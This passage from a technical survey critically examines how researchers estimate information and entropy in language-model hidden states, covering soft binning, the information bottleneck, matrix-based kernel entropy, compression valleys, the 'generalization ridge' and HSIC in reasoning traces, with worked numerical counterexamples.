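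| Prompt so far | Entropy of the prompts | GPT-2 XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Two countries | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Three countries | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Four countries | 18.2 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Four countries and the final comma | 18.2 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 85.6 |

The estimates are close to the exact values for one and two countries, but impossibly high for four. If Chen and colleagues had already subtracted the single-token term, the underlying estimates would be even higher. The 85.6-bit estimate also exceeds the McAllester–Stratos limit of about 44 bits for 303,600 samples, so even someone who knew nothing about the dataset could tell that it was not a guaranteed lower bound.

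The training procedure probably explains the excess, because it keeps the highest value that the critic reaches on its training data and uses no held-out set. The estimate can therefore grow as it did in the copying example, where it rose without limit because the sample contained no chance matches. Abdelaleem and colleagues' stopping rule is meant to prevent this.

Several of the reported patterns have simpler explanations. A comma that always follows a country adds no entropy, so the exact measure would also rise only with each new country. The differences between models in the last two rows must be estimation error, since the exact value is the same for all models. In ordinary sentences, the estimated information for GPT-2 XL levelled off at about 17 to 18 bits, close to the logarithm of the number of samples (log₂ 300,000 = 18.2). The plateau may therefore reflect the sample size rather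 than a point at which the meaning becomes settled.

Chen and colleagues also report that high and unstable values coincide with a kind of hallucination in which GPT-2 XL repeats items or continues a list wrongly. As the number of countries in a list rose from four to six, the share of correct continuations fell from 88 to 22 percent. The lists' average measure rose from 26.8 to 82.5, although six different countries in a random order have an entropy of only 26.9 bits. Longer lists may simply make both the model and the estimator less reliable.

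Model-written text scores higher than human-written text, which is the opposite of what true mutual information should show. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher scores to language models' preference for probable tokens, but more predictable text has lower entropy, which would lower the first term of the exact measure.

Their best evidence that the estimate responds to meaning is a test with shuffled words. At the seventh token, the estimated information between layers fell from 17.3 bits for normal sentences to 11.6 for shuffled ones, while the single-token values hardly changed. Shuffling the words within complete sentences cannot lower the sentences' entropy, so exact mutual information would not have fallen. The critic was evidently less able to match the states of successive layers when the words were out of order. That may reflect a real change in how the states are arranged, but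 the values cannot be read as bits of mutual information.

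## Soft binning and the compression of context during pretraining

The information in hidden states is hard to estimate, partly because the exact amount is so large. We can instead sort the states into a small number of groups and measure only the information the groups carry. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues did this with soft binning in *Learning is Forgetting*, and concluded that pretraining compresses context almost optimally by the standard of information bottleneck theory.

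### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise one variable in order to predict another. Given an input X and a target Y, it looks for a representation Z, computed from X, that keeps what predicts Y and discards the rest. The best Z minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z),

where β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the target is worth.

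In the toy corpus of number words, a state that records only singular or plural predicts the next token as well as one that records the exact word. It holds 1 bit of information about the context instead of 1.5, so it scores better on the information bottleneck objective.

The information plane plots each representation as a point, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. The bottleneck curve gives the highest achievable I(Y;Z) for each value of I(X;Z). *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) explains that if Z depends on Y only through X, the data processing inequality keeps every point on or below the diagonal I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z). It also explains that the curve follows this diagonal up to a height of H(Y) when the input X determines the target Y.

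When the input does not determine the target, the curve can lie well below the diagonal. In the toy corpus, the next token is "more" half the time regardless of the context, so a representation's information about the next token is at most half its information about the context. The curve rises with a slope of ½ up to the singular-or-plural state, then stays flat.

### From small classifiers to transformer layers

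Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked small classifiers in the information plane during training. They divided each neuron's output into 30 intervals and averaged over 50 random initialisations. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer phase of compression. Because they measured compression by binning, it reflected clustering rather than a loss of exact information.

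Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning*, objects that skip connections break the chain of representations the theory assumes. Transformers also have skip connections, but their layers, each taken as a whole, still form a chain because each layer computes its states only from those of the layer below.

Voita and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to transformers with six layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. In their left-to-right model, the clustered states lost information about the current token with depth and gained information about the next, which they interpreted as a trade-off between compression and prediction. The analysis covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens. With 10,000 clusters and 5 million token occurrences, chance coincidences alone could inflate the estimates by as much as about 1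 nat.

A second test, which did not depend on counting, measured how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. For each of 100 words, the test mixed the states of 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 states of easily confused words, such as "are" and "was" for "is". The results closely matched the information curves. In a similar test, neighbours in higher layers shared the previous token less often and the next token more often. These measurements compare the layers of trained models, so they do not show how the pattern develops during training.

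### The soft-entropy estimator

Following a large model through training requires a method that takes less compute than clustering. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Learning is Forgetting* has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers per state, and clustering would need a separate fit for every layer at each of about 150 checkpoints. The study used an estimator that needs only one pass through the text, taken from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

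1. Divide each hidden state by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw n random directions to serve as reference points. The study used 100.
3. Compute the cosine between the state and each reference direction, divide by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax. The state now has n weights that add up to 1.
4. Average the weights over all states of a layer and take the entropy of the average.
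5. Repeat step 4 for the states that share a label x, such as the same current token. Average these entropies over labels and subtract:

Î = H(average weights) − Σ p(x) · H(average weights for label x).

The study divides the result by ln n, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averages it over layers.

Suppose we pick one reference direction at random for each state, using the state's weights as probabilities. Then Î, which we can call soft information, is the mutual information between the label and the direction we picked. Apart from sampling error, Î cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits or, by the data processing inequality, the exact information between the label and the state.

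The temperature plays the part of a bin width. Suppose two equally likely contexts give different states and there are two reference directions. The exact information about the context is 1 bit, but the soft information in bits depends on the temperature:

| Cosines of the two states with the two references | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
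| (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so at a fixed temperature the states of wider models would appear more evenly spread. The study therefore sets the temperature ε to about 1/√(2d ln n), which is about 0.0046 for n = 100 directions in 5,120 dimensions. A state then typically gives most of its weight to a few of the 100 directions.

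Conklin tested the estimator on samples from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, after converting its output to the entropy of a continuous variable. It was more accurate than binning every coordinate but, in high dimensions, slightly less accurate than clustering. These results support using the estimator to measure how widely vectors spread, but it cannot recover the entropy of a transformer's exact states, which is far above 6.6 bits.

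*Learning is Forgetting* reports slightly higher values with 50 reference directions than with 100, and attributes the difference to more bins reducing mutual information. Lorenzen and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary binning, where the estimates rose at every layer as the number of bins increased from 30 to 100 to 256. The division by ln n is a better explanation, because ln 100 is 18 percent larger than ln 50, so the information in bits could rise by up to 18 percent and still fall on the normalised scale.

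### Labels for what comes before and after

The natural label for a state is its whole context, but almost every long context occurs only once, which leaves nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore back off to between one and four tokens, an approach they take from older language models that counted short word sequences. They label the text after the state in the same way. If each word is a token, the state at "dog" in "yesterday the old dog barked at the postman loudly" has these labels:

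| Width | Label for the context | Label for what follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | barked |
| 2 | old dog | barked at |
| 3 | the old dog | barked at the |
| 4 | yesterday the old dog | barked at the postman |

Only the labels change with the width. The state is always the one at "dog", and it has seen everything before it.

Later positions attend to the state, so training also adjusts it to help predict tokens beyond the next one. The target can therefore include several tokens. Conklin and colleagues call the soft information about the context label "complexity" and the soft information about the following label "expressivity". They call expressivity divided by complexity "optimality". A model with an optimality of 1 lies on the diagonal of the information plane, which they use as the bottleneck bound.

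### Expansion, then compression

The main experiment used OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples from C4, a large web crawl, through the checkpoints, with at most 512 tokens of context. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity first rose together. Complexity with one-token labels then slowly fell while expressivity held steady, so the model moved toward the diagonal. The fall began roughly when next-token prediction loss started to level off.

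With three- and four-token labels, both quantities fell in the second phase, and the model came closer to the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the phrases before and after a position are so statistically similar that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. The rise and fall also appeared with 50 reference directions and on two other datasets, one of instructions and one of exam questions.

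The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model expanded, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues conclude that compressing data of a given complexity may require a minimum number of parameters.

Other models complicate this explanation. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, behaved much like the small OLMo2. But Pythia 1.4B, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compressed, while Pythia 6.9B, trained on the same data, was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger Pythia was undertrained. The ratio of training data to model size may therefore matter more than a size threshold, although the model families also differ in their data and training methods.

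Other measures show compression in small models. In the thesis, the soft entropy of Pythia 410M fell late in training, but that of BERT, a masked language model, did not. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many directions the last-layer states effectively occupy. In OLMo2 and Pythia models, some with fewer than a billion parameters, this number collapsed during the first training steps, then grew two- to threefold and finally shrank. Small models can therefore concentrate their states in fewer directions, even if their soft information does not approach the diagonal. Because of the early collapse, training has three phases by this measure instead of two.

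### The share of local context

Conklin and colleagues subtracted the soft information for one label width from that for the next to estimate what each additional token of context contributes. Labels of up to four tokens accounted for most of the soft entropy in the OLMo2 models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the current token accounted for a larger share, and the tokens before it for a smaller share, than in the larger models.

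By contrast, almost all the exact information concerns more distant text. A 512-token context contains roughly 1,500 bits at 3 bits per token, and the last four tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can account for at most 66 of those bits, or about 4 percent. The two results are compatible because the soft information describes only the broad direction a state points in. States that follow the same few words tend to point in similar directions, and earlier text makes smaller differences.

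The entropy that four-token labels don't explain is harder to interpret. Conklin and colleagues suggest that it reflects finer distinctions from the rest of the context, but some of it must come from the softmax, which spreads the weight of even a single state over several reference directions. In the first row of the temperature example, at ε = 0.1, the soft entropy is 1 bit and the label explains 0.47 bits. The label already identifies the state, so the other 0.53 bits carry no information.

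Repeated labels are also needed to separate the contributions of different widths. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses vectors of random bits to illustrate the general problem. With 1,000 samples, the estimated entropy fell below the true value at about eight dimensions and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Soft binning avoids this problem for the states as a whole, because millions of states share only 100 reference directions, but not for a four-token phrase that occurs once. The entropy for such a label is estimated from a single state, so it is usually too low, which exaggerates how much the label explains.

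### How lossless states can show compression

None of these curves can show the model losing exact information about its context. The injectivity theorem holds after every finite number of training steps, so the exact information stays at H(Cₜ) during both expansion and compression. Training changes how far apart the states are relative to the temperature.

In the temperature example, if training moves the two states from the first row of the table to the second, the soft information at ε = 0.1 drops from 0.47 bit to 0.03. The states remain different, and at ε = 0.01 the soft information is still 0.87 bit. In expansion, the states move from the second row to the first.

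Normalising the states prevents one artefact of ordinary binning, since halving every state leaves its direction unchanged. Other invertible changes can still affect the estimate. If we add the same very long vector to every state, all the states point in nearly the same direction and the soft information falls almost to zero, even though subtracting the vector would recover the original states. A shared component that grows during training could therefore look like compression, even if the differences between contexts stayed as large as before. Normalising the states also discards any information in their lengths.

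Small differences between states may affect the model's performance. When Li and colleagues removed the 10 directions in which the states of OLMo2 7B varied most, the model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 percent. When they kept only those 10 directions, accuracy fell to 15.5 percent. The directions with less variation therefore contained information needed to answer the questions, although they have less influence on cosines with random reference directions.

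"Forgetting" can mean two different things here. In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that a model must forget because trillions of training tokens cannot fit into billions of weights. This is certainly true of word-for-word storage, since a billion 16-bit weights provide only 0.004 bits for each of 4 trillion tokens. But the experiments measure how hidden states reflect the text that the model is currently reading. Compression of these states therefore cannot show how much of the training data the weights retain.

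### Why the diagonal is not a bound here

The claim that models approach optimal compression depends on the diagonal being a limit. The diagonal is a limit when the whole context is used, because a hidden state is computed from the context and has no other access to the text that follows. But the experiments replace the whole context with a label of one to four tokens, and the state is computed from more text than the label contains, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

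In a corpus with two equally likely texts, "feed the cat" and "walk the dog", the second token is always "the", so the state at that position carries 0 bits about a one-token context label. It can still carry 1 bit about the next token, because the first word determines it. This point lies above the diagonal without violating any theorem. If the context label is instead the two-token sequence "feed the" or "walk the", both values are 1 bit and the point lies on the diagonal.

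The general relation follows from expanding I(X,Y;Z) with the chain rule in both orders:

I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) − I(Y;Z|X).

The diagonal is a bound when the last term is zero, meaning the state gives no information about the target beyond what the label gives. A language model uses earlier text to predict what follows, so this term is generally positive for short labels. Conklin and colleagues found that some models appeared to cross the diagonal with four-token labels, and attributed this to noise from sparse samples. Some of the crossings could be real, because no inequality rules them out.

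The diagonal can also make a model look further from optimal than it is. According to a footnote in the study, the diagonal is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. The text that follows is uncertain even when the context is known, and for such targets Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe a curve that bends rather than a straight line. In the toy corpus of number words, no representation can have a ratio above 0.5, so a model that reached that limit would be optimal but would appear to be only halfway to the bound.

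Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the curve numerically from 300,000 C4 sentences, but the calculation stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They therefore assumed that the curve follows the diagonal until it levels off. Their largest successful calculation put this point at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest one-token complexity of any final model was 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a possible 6.6 on the soft scale. The final models are all well below the point where the curve levels off, but this does not show that the curve follows the diagonal up to that point.

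Sparse labels can push the ratio toward 1 even in an untrained network. If every label before and after a state occurs only once, each label corresponds to a single state, so the average entropy is the same given the context label or the following label. Complexity and expressivity are then equal, and the ratio is exactly 1. Four-token labels are much closer to this extreme than single tokens, which could partly explain why longer labels bring models closer to the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues report that estimates for up to three tokens begin to settle by 5,000 samples. A comparison with randomly shuffled labels would show how much of each estimate comes from sparsity.

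A ratio of 1 does not imply good prediction either. For cases where the input determines the target, Kolchinsky and colleagues construct a representation that copies the target with some probability and otherwise outputs a constant. Its ratio is 1 however small that probability is.

The ratio can still describe how a model organises its states. A higher ratio means that the states' broad directions depend more on the text to come, relative to the text just read. Voita and colleagues found that this balance shifts with depth in a trained language model. The OLMo2 results suggest that it also shifts during training in the larger models, at least for one-token labels, where repeated labels are most common. The OLMo2 study averages over layers, so its results do not show whether all layers change or only some.

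### Correlation with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished open models with their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The rank correlations, with one-token labels for the first three measures, were as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
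| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Better models had less soft information about the current token, but not reliably more about the next. The association with the ratio therefore seems to come more from complexity than from expressivity. The uncertainty range around 0.52 would be roughly 0.3 to 0.7 if the 47 models were independent, but they come from only six families, whose members share data and training methods, so the true uncertainty is larger.

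The last measure uses 10,000 samples of preference data, which pair a prompt with one answer that raters preferred and one they rejected. Each answer is labeled "preferred" or "rejected", and the soft information measures how far the directions of the hidden states separate the two labels. Conklin and colleagues note that preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct. A model that can tell good answers from bad ones should also do well on benchmarks, so the correlation may be high partly because the preference measure and the benchmarks reflect the same ability.

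Preference information correlated more strongly than the ratio (0.39 versus 0.07) with performance on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, consistently raised preference information in Llama models, but in Gemma models the increase was consistent only in the most recent generation.

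None of these comparisons shows that compression improves performance. Newer models tend to have more and better training data, which could raise their scores and also change the directions of their states. Conklin and colleagues also report correlations adjusted for parameter count, but that adjustment does not account for differences in data or training. They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, and leave testing these uses to future work.

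An experiment that directly changes compression provides better evidence about cause. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a training method that alternates between memorisation and compression. For a GPT-2 model trained on web text, the method halved an entropy-like measure of how widely the states spread and improved the cross-entropy by 4.8 percent. This is consistent with compression being useful, but the method also changes what the model optimises at each stage of training, so the improvement may not come from the narrower spread. Compression is also not always necessary, as Goldfeld and colleagues showed with a classifier that they kept from forming tight clusters.

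## Entropy computed from similarities between hidden states

Matrix-based entropy compares hidden states with one another, rather than with a fixed set of reference directions as soft binning does, and needs neither bins nor a trained critic. *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe, 2012) proposed it as a way to compute an entropy-like number directly from samples, without estimating probabilities.

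1. Collect N vectors, such as the hidden states at the last token of N texts.
2. Compute a similarity for every pair of vectors with a function called a kernel. The linear kernel is the dot product. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.
3. Put the similarities into an N × N matrix and divide it by its trace, the sum of its diagonal. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N are then non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities.
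4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

With the linear kernel, each eigenvalue is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. S is close to zero when one direction accounts for almost all of the total. It reaches its maximum, ln N, when the similarity between different vectors is zero (*Computationally Efficient Approximations for Matrix-based Renyi's Entropy*, 2021). Physicists apply the same formula to quantum states and call it von Neumann entropy. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) describes its use in machine learning as a measure of diversity.

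A second formula handles vectors that come in pairs, such as a state and the embedding of the token that follows it. Multiply the two similarity matrices A and B entry by entry, and rescale the result to trace one. Two examples now count as similar only if their states are similar and their next tokens are too. The matrix-based mutual information is

I = S(A) + S(B) − S(A∘B),

where A∘B is the rescaled product. The formula copies Shannon's H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and *Multivariate Extension of Matrix-based Renyi's α-order Entropy Functional* (2018) presents it as an analogy with that definition.

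### Distinct states that look alike

Suppose 64 equally likely contexts each produce their own unit vector, and every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.95. The exact entropy is ln 64 = 4.16 nats. The squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives each pair a similarity of e^−0.05 = 0.951. The rescaled matrix has one eigenvalue of (1 + 63 × 0.951)/64 = 0.952 and 63 of about 0.0008, which give an entropy of only 0.39 nats.

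Mutual information shrinks even more. If the second variable is an exact copy of the first, the exact mutual information is again 4.16 nats. The matrix-based values, in nats, depend on how far apart the 64 states are:

| Cosine between states | Matrix-based entropy | Matrix-based information about an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 2.53 |

Moving the states apart makes the last column 30 times larger, although the states identify the context perfectly in every row.

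The estimate also depends on the kernel width. A width of 0.1 would give 4.16 nats for the first row's entropy, which is correct to two decimals. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) lists the width as a crucial factor in such estimates, along with the scale and dimension of the vectors. *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (Bach, 2022) shows that kernel entropy equals Shannon entropy for discrete values when different values have zero similarity, and approaches it as the width goes to zero. For hidden states this limit is useless, because a narrow enough kernel gives ln N for any N different texts at every layer after the first. A wider kernel gives entropy curves that vary with depth, but this variation depends on the distances between states.

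Bach also proves that the kernel version of KL divergence never exceeds the Shannon version. Matrix-based mutual information is a kernel divergence of this kind, so when it is low, the Shannon mutual information could still be any larger amount. A high value doesn't guarantee that the Shannon mutual information is high, because in a finite sample the upper bound is the plug-in estimate, which is too high when states do not repeat.

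The measure's main advantage is that its sampling error shrinks as 1/√N whatever the dimension of the vectors, as Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues show. A few hundred states with thousands of coordinates can therefore give a stable number, but it converges to the kernel quantity, not to Shannon entropy. *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2013) presents the measure as a new quantity that satisfies axioms similar to those for entropy rather than as an estimator of Shannon entropy, and *DiME* (2023) calls matrix-based quantities "tractable surrogates".

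### Better features in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used matrix-based entropy to explain why a model's intermediate layers often produce better text embeddings than its last layer, which is the one people usually use. Text embeddings are vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as classification and clustering. On 32 embedding tasks, some intermediate layer almost always did better than the last, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for decoder-only transformers, for the state space model Mamba and for BERT, which reads text in both directions.

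To look for a cause, Skean and colleagues computed prompt entropy, for which the N vectors are the states of all the tokens in one text. In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, prompt entropy dropped in the middle layers and rose again toward the end. The drop grew during training and was greater in larger models. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters, as an information bottleneck would.

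Prompt entropy describes how varied the hidden states within one text are. For example, it fell when the researchers replaced more of a text's tokens with repeats. It cannot be an estimate of how much the model's hidden states encode about the text, because the exact entropy for a single text is zero.

Intermediate layers can also have better features without a valley in entropy. BERT's prompt entropy stayed high at all depths and Mamba's was fairly flat, yet the intermediate layers of both models outperformed their last layers. In Pythia 410M, layers with lower prompt entropy tended to do better on the embedding tasks, and *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and scores on a knowledge benchmark across the later layers of Llama 3. But neighbouring layers of one model are not independent observations, and any two quantities that change direction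 in the middle of the network will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

A theorem in *Layer by Layer* states that log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z), where InfoNCE is the loss of a trained critic. The paper interprets H(Z) as matrix-based entropy, which would link that entropy to information, but the proof is about Shannon entropy and the interpretation is only an analogy. In the example with 64 states, I(X;Z) is 4.16 nats and the matrix-based entropy is 0.39, so the inequality fails if matrix-based entropy replaces Shannon entropy.

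Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the state at the first position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. If M is that state's squared length and R is the sum of the other squared lengths, the largest eigenvalue is at least M/(M + R), so one very long vector can push the entropy toward zero. A set of 63 perpendicular unit vectors has a matrix-based entropy of ln 63 = 4.14 nats. Adding another perpendicular vector, 100 times as long, lowers it to 0.06.

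Measurements on 7,500 mathematics problems fit this explanation. In six models, entropy fell at the layers where the marker's state grew, and the changes in entropy and in the state's length had an average correlation of −0.9. The researchers then removed the first layer's feed-forward correction in Llama 3 8B, but only at the marker's position. The marker's state stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' states, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

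When every text begins with the same marker, the causal mask makes the marker's state identical in all of them. That state carries no information about the text, yet it produces the valley in the entropy curve. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle of the network as a compression phase, partly because the same long state attracts attention and so limits how much information mixes between tokens. The entropy curve alone does not establish this claim about how the model computes.

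They also showed that the best layer depends on the task. Linear probes classified texts best from layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way up the network, while next-token predictions read directly from each layer improved all the way to the last one.

### The generalization ridge

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) make the stronger claim that information about the next token itself peaks before the last layers. They call this peak the generalization ridge. In their account, the layers at the ridge hold features that work on new kinds of data, while the final layers specialise in patterns memorised from training.

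They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B to infer family relationships from short stories (CLUTRR), answer multiple-choice questions about common sense (ECQA), and continue arithmetic sequences. For each layer, they took the state at the last token of the input and the input embedding of the correct next token, scaled both to length one, and computed the matrix-based mutual information between them with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. They averaged the results over five random samples of 100 test examples.

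The arithmetic task is the easiest to analyse. Each sequence starts at a random number and repeatedly adds a fixed step modulo K. With K = 5, a start of 1 and a step of 2, the sequence is 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 1 and so on. Random numbers between the terms act as noise. The model sees nine terms and predicts the tenth. All training sequences used K = 13, and the out-of-distribution test used other values of K between 5 and about 25.

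The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small, with accuracies from applying the readout directly to each layer:

| Layer | Matrix-based information | Accuracy for K = 13 | Accuracy for other K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.20% | 35.37% |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.40% | 56.90% |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.17% | 52.67% |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.17% | 50.00% |

The measured information fell by 93 percent between layers 10 and 12. Similar rises and falls appeared in the other models and tasks, and also when Qwen and Llama wrote news summaries and the target was the whole reference summary, although the peak in that case came in early to intermediate layers.

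### Checking the ridge against accuracy

A readout that usually finds the right answer in a state proves that the state contains information about the answer. For K = 13 there are 13 possible answers, which are equally likely if the starting numbers are, so their entropy is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. At layer 12 the readout is wrong 6.83 percent of the time. The sharper form of Fano's inequality counts the entropy of being right or wrong, here 0.36 bit, instead of a full bit. It also counts only the 12 other answers after an error. The remaining uncertainty is then at most

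0.36 + 0.0683 × log₂ 12 = 0.60 bit,

so the state holds at least 3.1 bits, or 2.15 nats, about the answer. The measured value is 0.0188 nats.

The same calculation gives minimum values of 0.72 nats at layer 10 and 1.54 at layer 11. Even the highest measured value, 0.2721, is below the minimum for its layer. Over the last three layers, the minimum rises while the measured information falls. The measured information is still too low when the other values of K are included, because the overall accuracy of 71.58 percent at layer 12 requires about 1.5 bits, or 1 nat.

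Shannon information therefore cannot fall after layer 10 by anything close to the measured amount, and by the injectivity theorem it does not fall at all. With K fixed at 13, the nine visible terms determine the tenth, and each layer's state almost surely determines the visible terms. The exact information is therefore 3.70 bits at every layer, including the first, where the measure gives 0.0002 nats and the readout has zero accuracy.

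The information could fall this much because the states crowd closer together, even if they still identify the answer perfectly. Suppose each of the 13 answers has its own state and the answers' embeddings have pairwise cosines of 0.5. The matrix-based mutual information is 0.28 nats if the states have pairwise cosines of 0.93, and 0.02 nats if those cosines rise to 0.997. These values are close to those at layers 10 and 12. Matrix-based mutual information cannot exceed the matrix-based entropy of the states, which is only 0.03 nats when their cosines are 0.997. Comparing the mutual information with this entropy at each layer would show whether crowding explains the ridge.

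Another possible explanation is the choice of target. The kernel compares states with input embeddings, so the result depends on whether answers with similar embeddings also have similar states. Chang and colleagues mention that later layers may reduce alignment with the target embeddings. This alignment is between patterns of similarity, since applying the same rotation to every state would leave the measure unchanged. To choose between two numbers with similar embeddings, a final layer may have to move their states apart, which would weaken this alignment while making the answer easier to read.

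Chang and colleagues found that Laplacian and polynomial kernels give curves of the same shape as the Gaussian kernel, so the ridge is less likely to be an artifact of the Gaussian formula. But all three kernels depend on how close the states are, so their agreement cannot distinguish a change in information from a change in geometry.

### Evidence that does not depend on the kernel

The last two layers raise accuracy for K = 13, the modulus used in training, from 53.40 percent at layer 10 to 93.17 percent at layer 12. Accuracy for other values of K falls slightly over the same layers, from 56.90 to 50.00 percent.

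It is unclear how general layer 10 is. A rule that adds the step and never wraps around is right about half the time for any K, so 57 percent accuracy does not require modular arithmetic with an unfamiliar modulus. It is also unclear whether the last layers memorise. There are only 13 × 12 = 156 number sequences for K = 13, and the 10,000 training examples repeat each about 64 times with different noise. The model could score well by memorising the sequences or by learning to wrap around at 13.

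An experiment with residual scaling gives more direct evidence about what the layers do. Chang and colleagues froze the fine-tuned models and multiplied each layer's correction by an adjustable number, initially 1. They then trained only these multipliers, either on the original task or on out-of-distribution data. For the models fine-tuned on ECQA, the out-of-distribution data were the family stories of CLUTRR. Training on the original task gave the final layers relatively more weight, and training on the other data gave them less. The second kind of training changed accuracy as follows:

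| Model and original task | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, arithmetic | 39.3% → 65.4% | 100.0% → 71.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, CLUTRR | 28.7% → 32.7% | 95.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, ECQA | 4.2% → 14.9% | 98.1% → 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 0.0% → 21.1% | 95.0% → 67.6% |

The experiment tests the effect of changing the network, so it supports the view that late corrections are tuned to the training task. It does not show that the model generalises better without them, because the multipliers were trained on the same kind of data used to test them. The models in the ECQA rows had also learned to answer with a letter from A to E, whereas CLUTRR requires a word such as "grandmother", so weakening their last layers may have helped mainly by making letter answers less likely.

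Attention patterns provide weaker support. In Qwen, average attention to the correct ECQA option peaked at 0.2307 in layer 17 and fell to 0.0104 in the last layer. It may have fallen because earlier layers had already copied the relevant content to the last position. The paper's other layerwise measure, incremental information gain, applies the same kernel formula to each layer's correction, so it has the same problem.

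### Information peaks in reasoning traces

Researchers have also used kernels to track how information changes along a text instead of from layer to layer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, studied models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They measured the dependence between the last-layer state at each generated token and the state the model produces when it reads only the correct answer. The dependence was low and steady at most tokens but jumped at a few. Many of the jumps came at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which the researchers call thinking tokens.

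Their measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n pairs with similarity matrices K and L, it is

HSIC = tr(K H L H)/(n − 1)²,

where H subtracts row and column averages and tr is the trace. HSIC is large when examples that are unusually similar in one variable are also unusually similar in the other. With a suitable kernel, its exact value is zero only if the variables are independent. It has no logarithm and its unit is not the bit, so it measures dependence without measuring an amount of information.

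The published values are hard to interpret even as HSIC. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so the formula cannot give values much above 1 for any sizeable sample, but the averages for the Qwen-based models range from 1.3 to 4.0 and must be on some other scale. The formula also needs many pairs of vectors, whereas each curve follows a single problem, which supplies only one pair per step. Qian and colleagues do not explain where the other pairs come from.

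Exact mutual information between the hidden state and the correct answer could not show these peaks. For a single problem it is zero, because the correct answer is fixed. Across many problems, the state at the first generated token almost surely determines the question and therefore the correct answer, so it already contains all the information about the answer before the reasoning starts. The reasoning adds computation, which can make the answer easier to read from the state.

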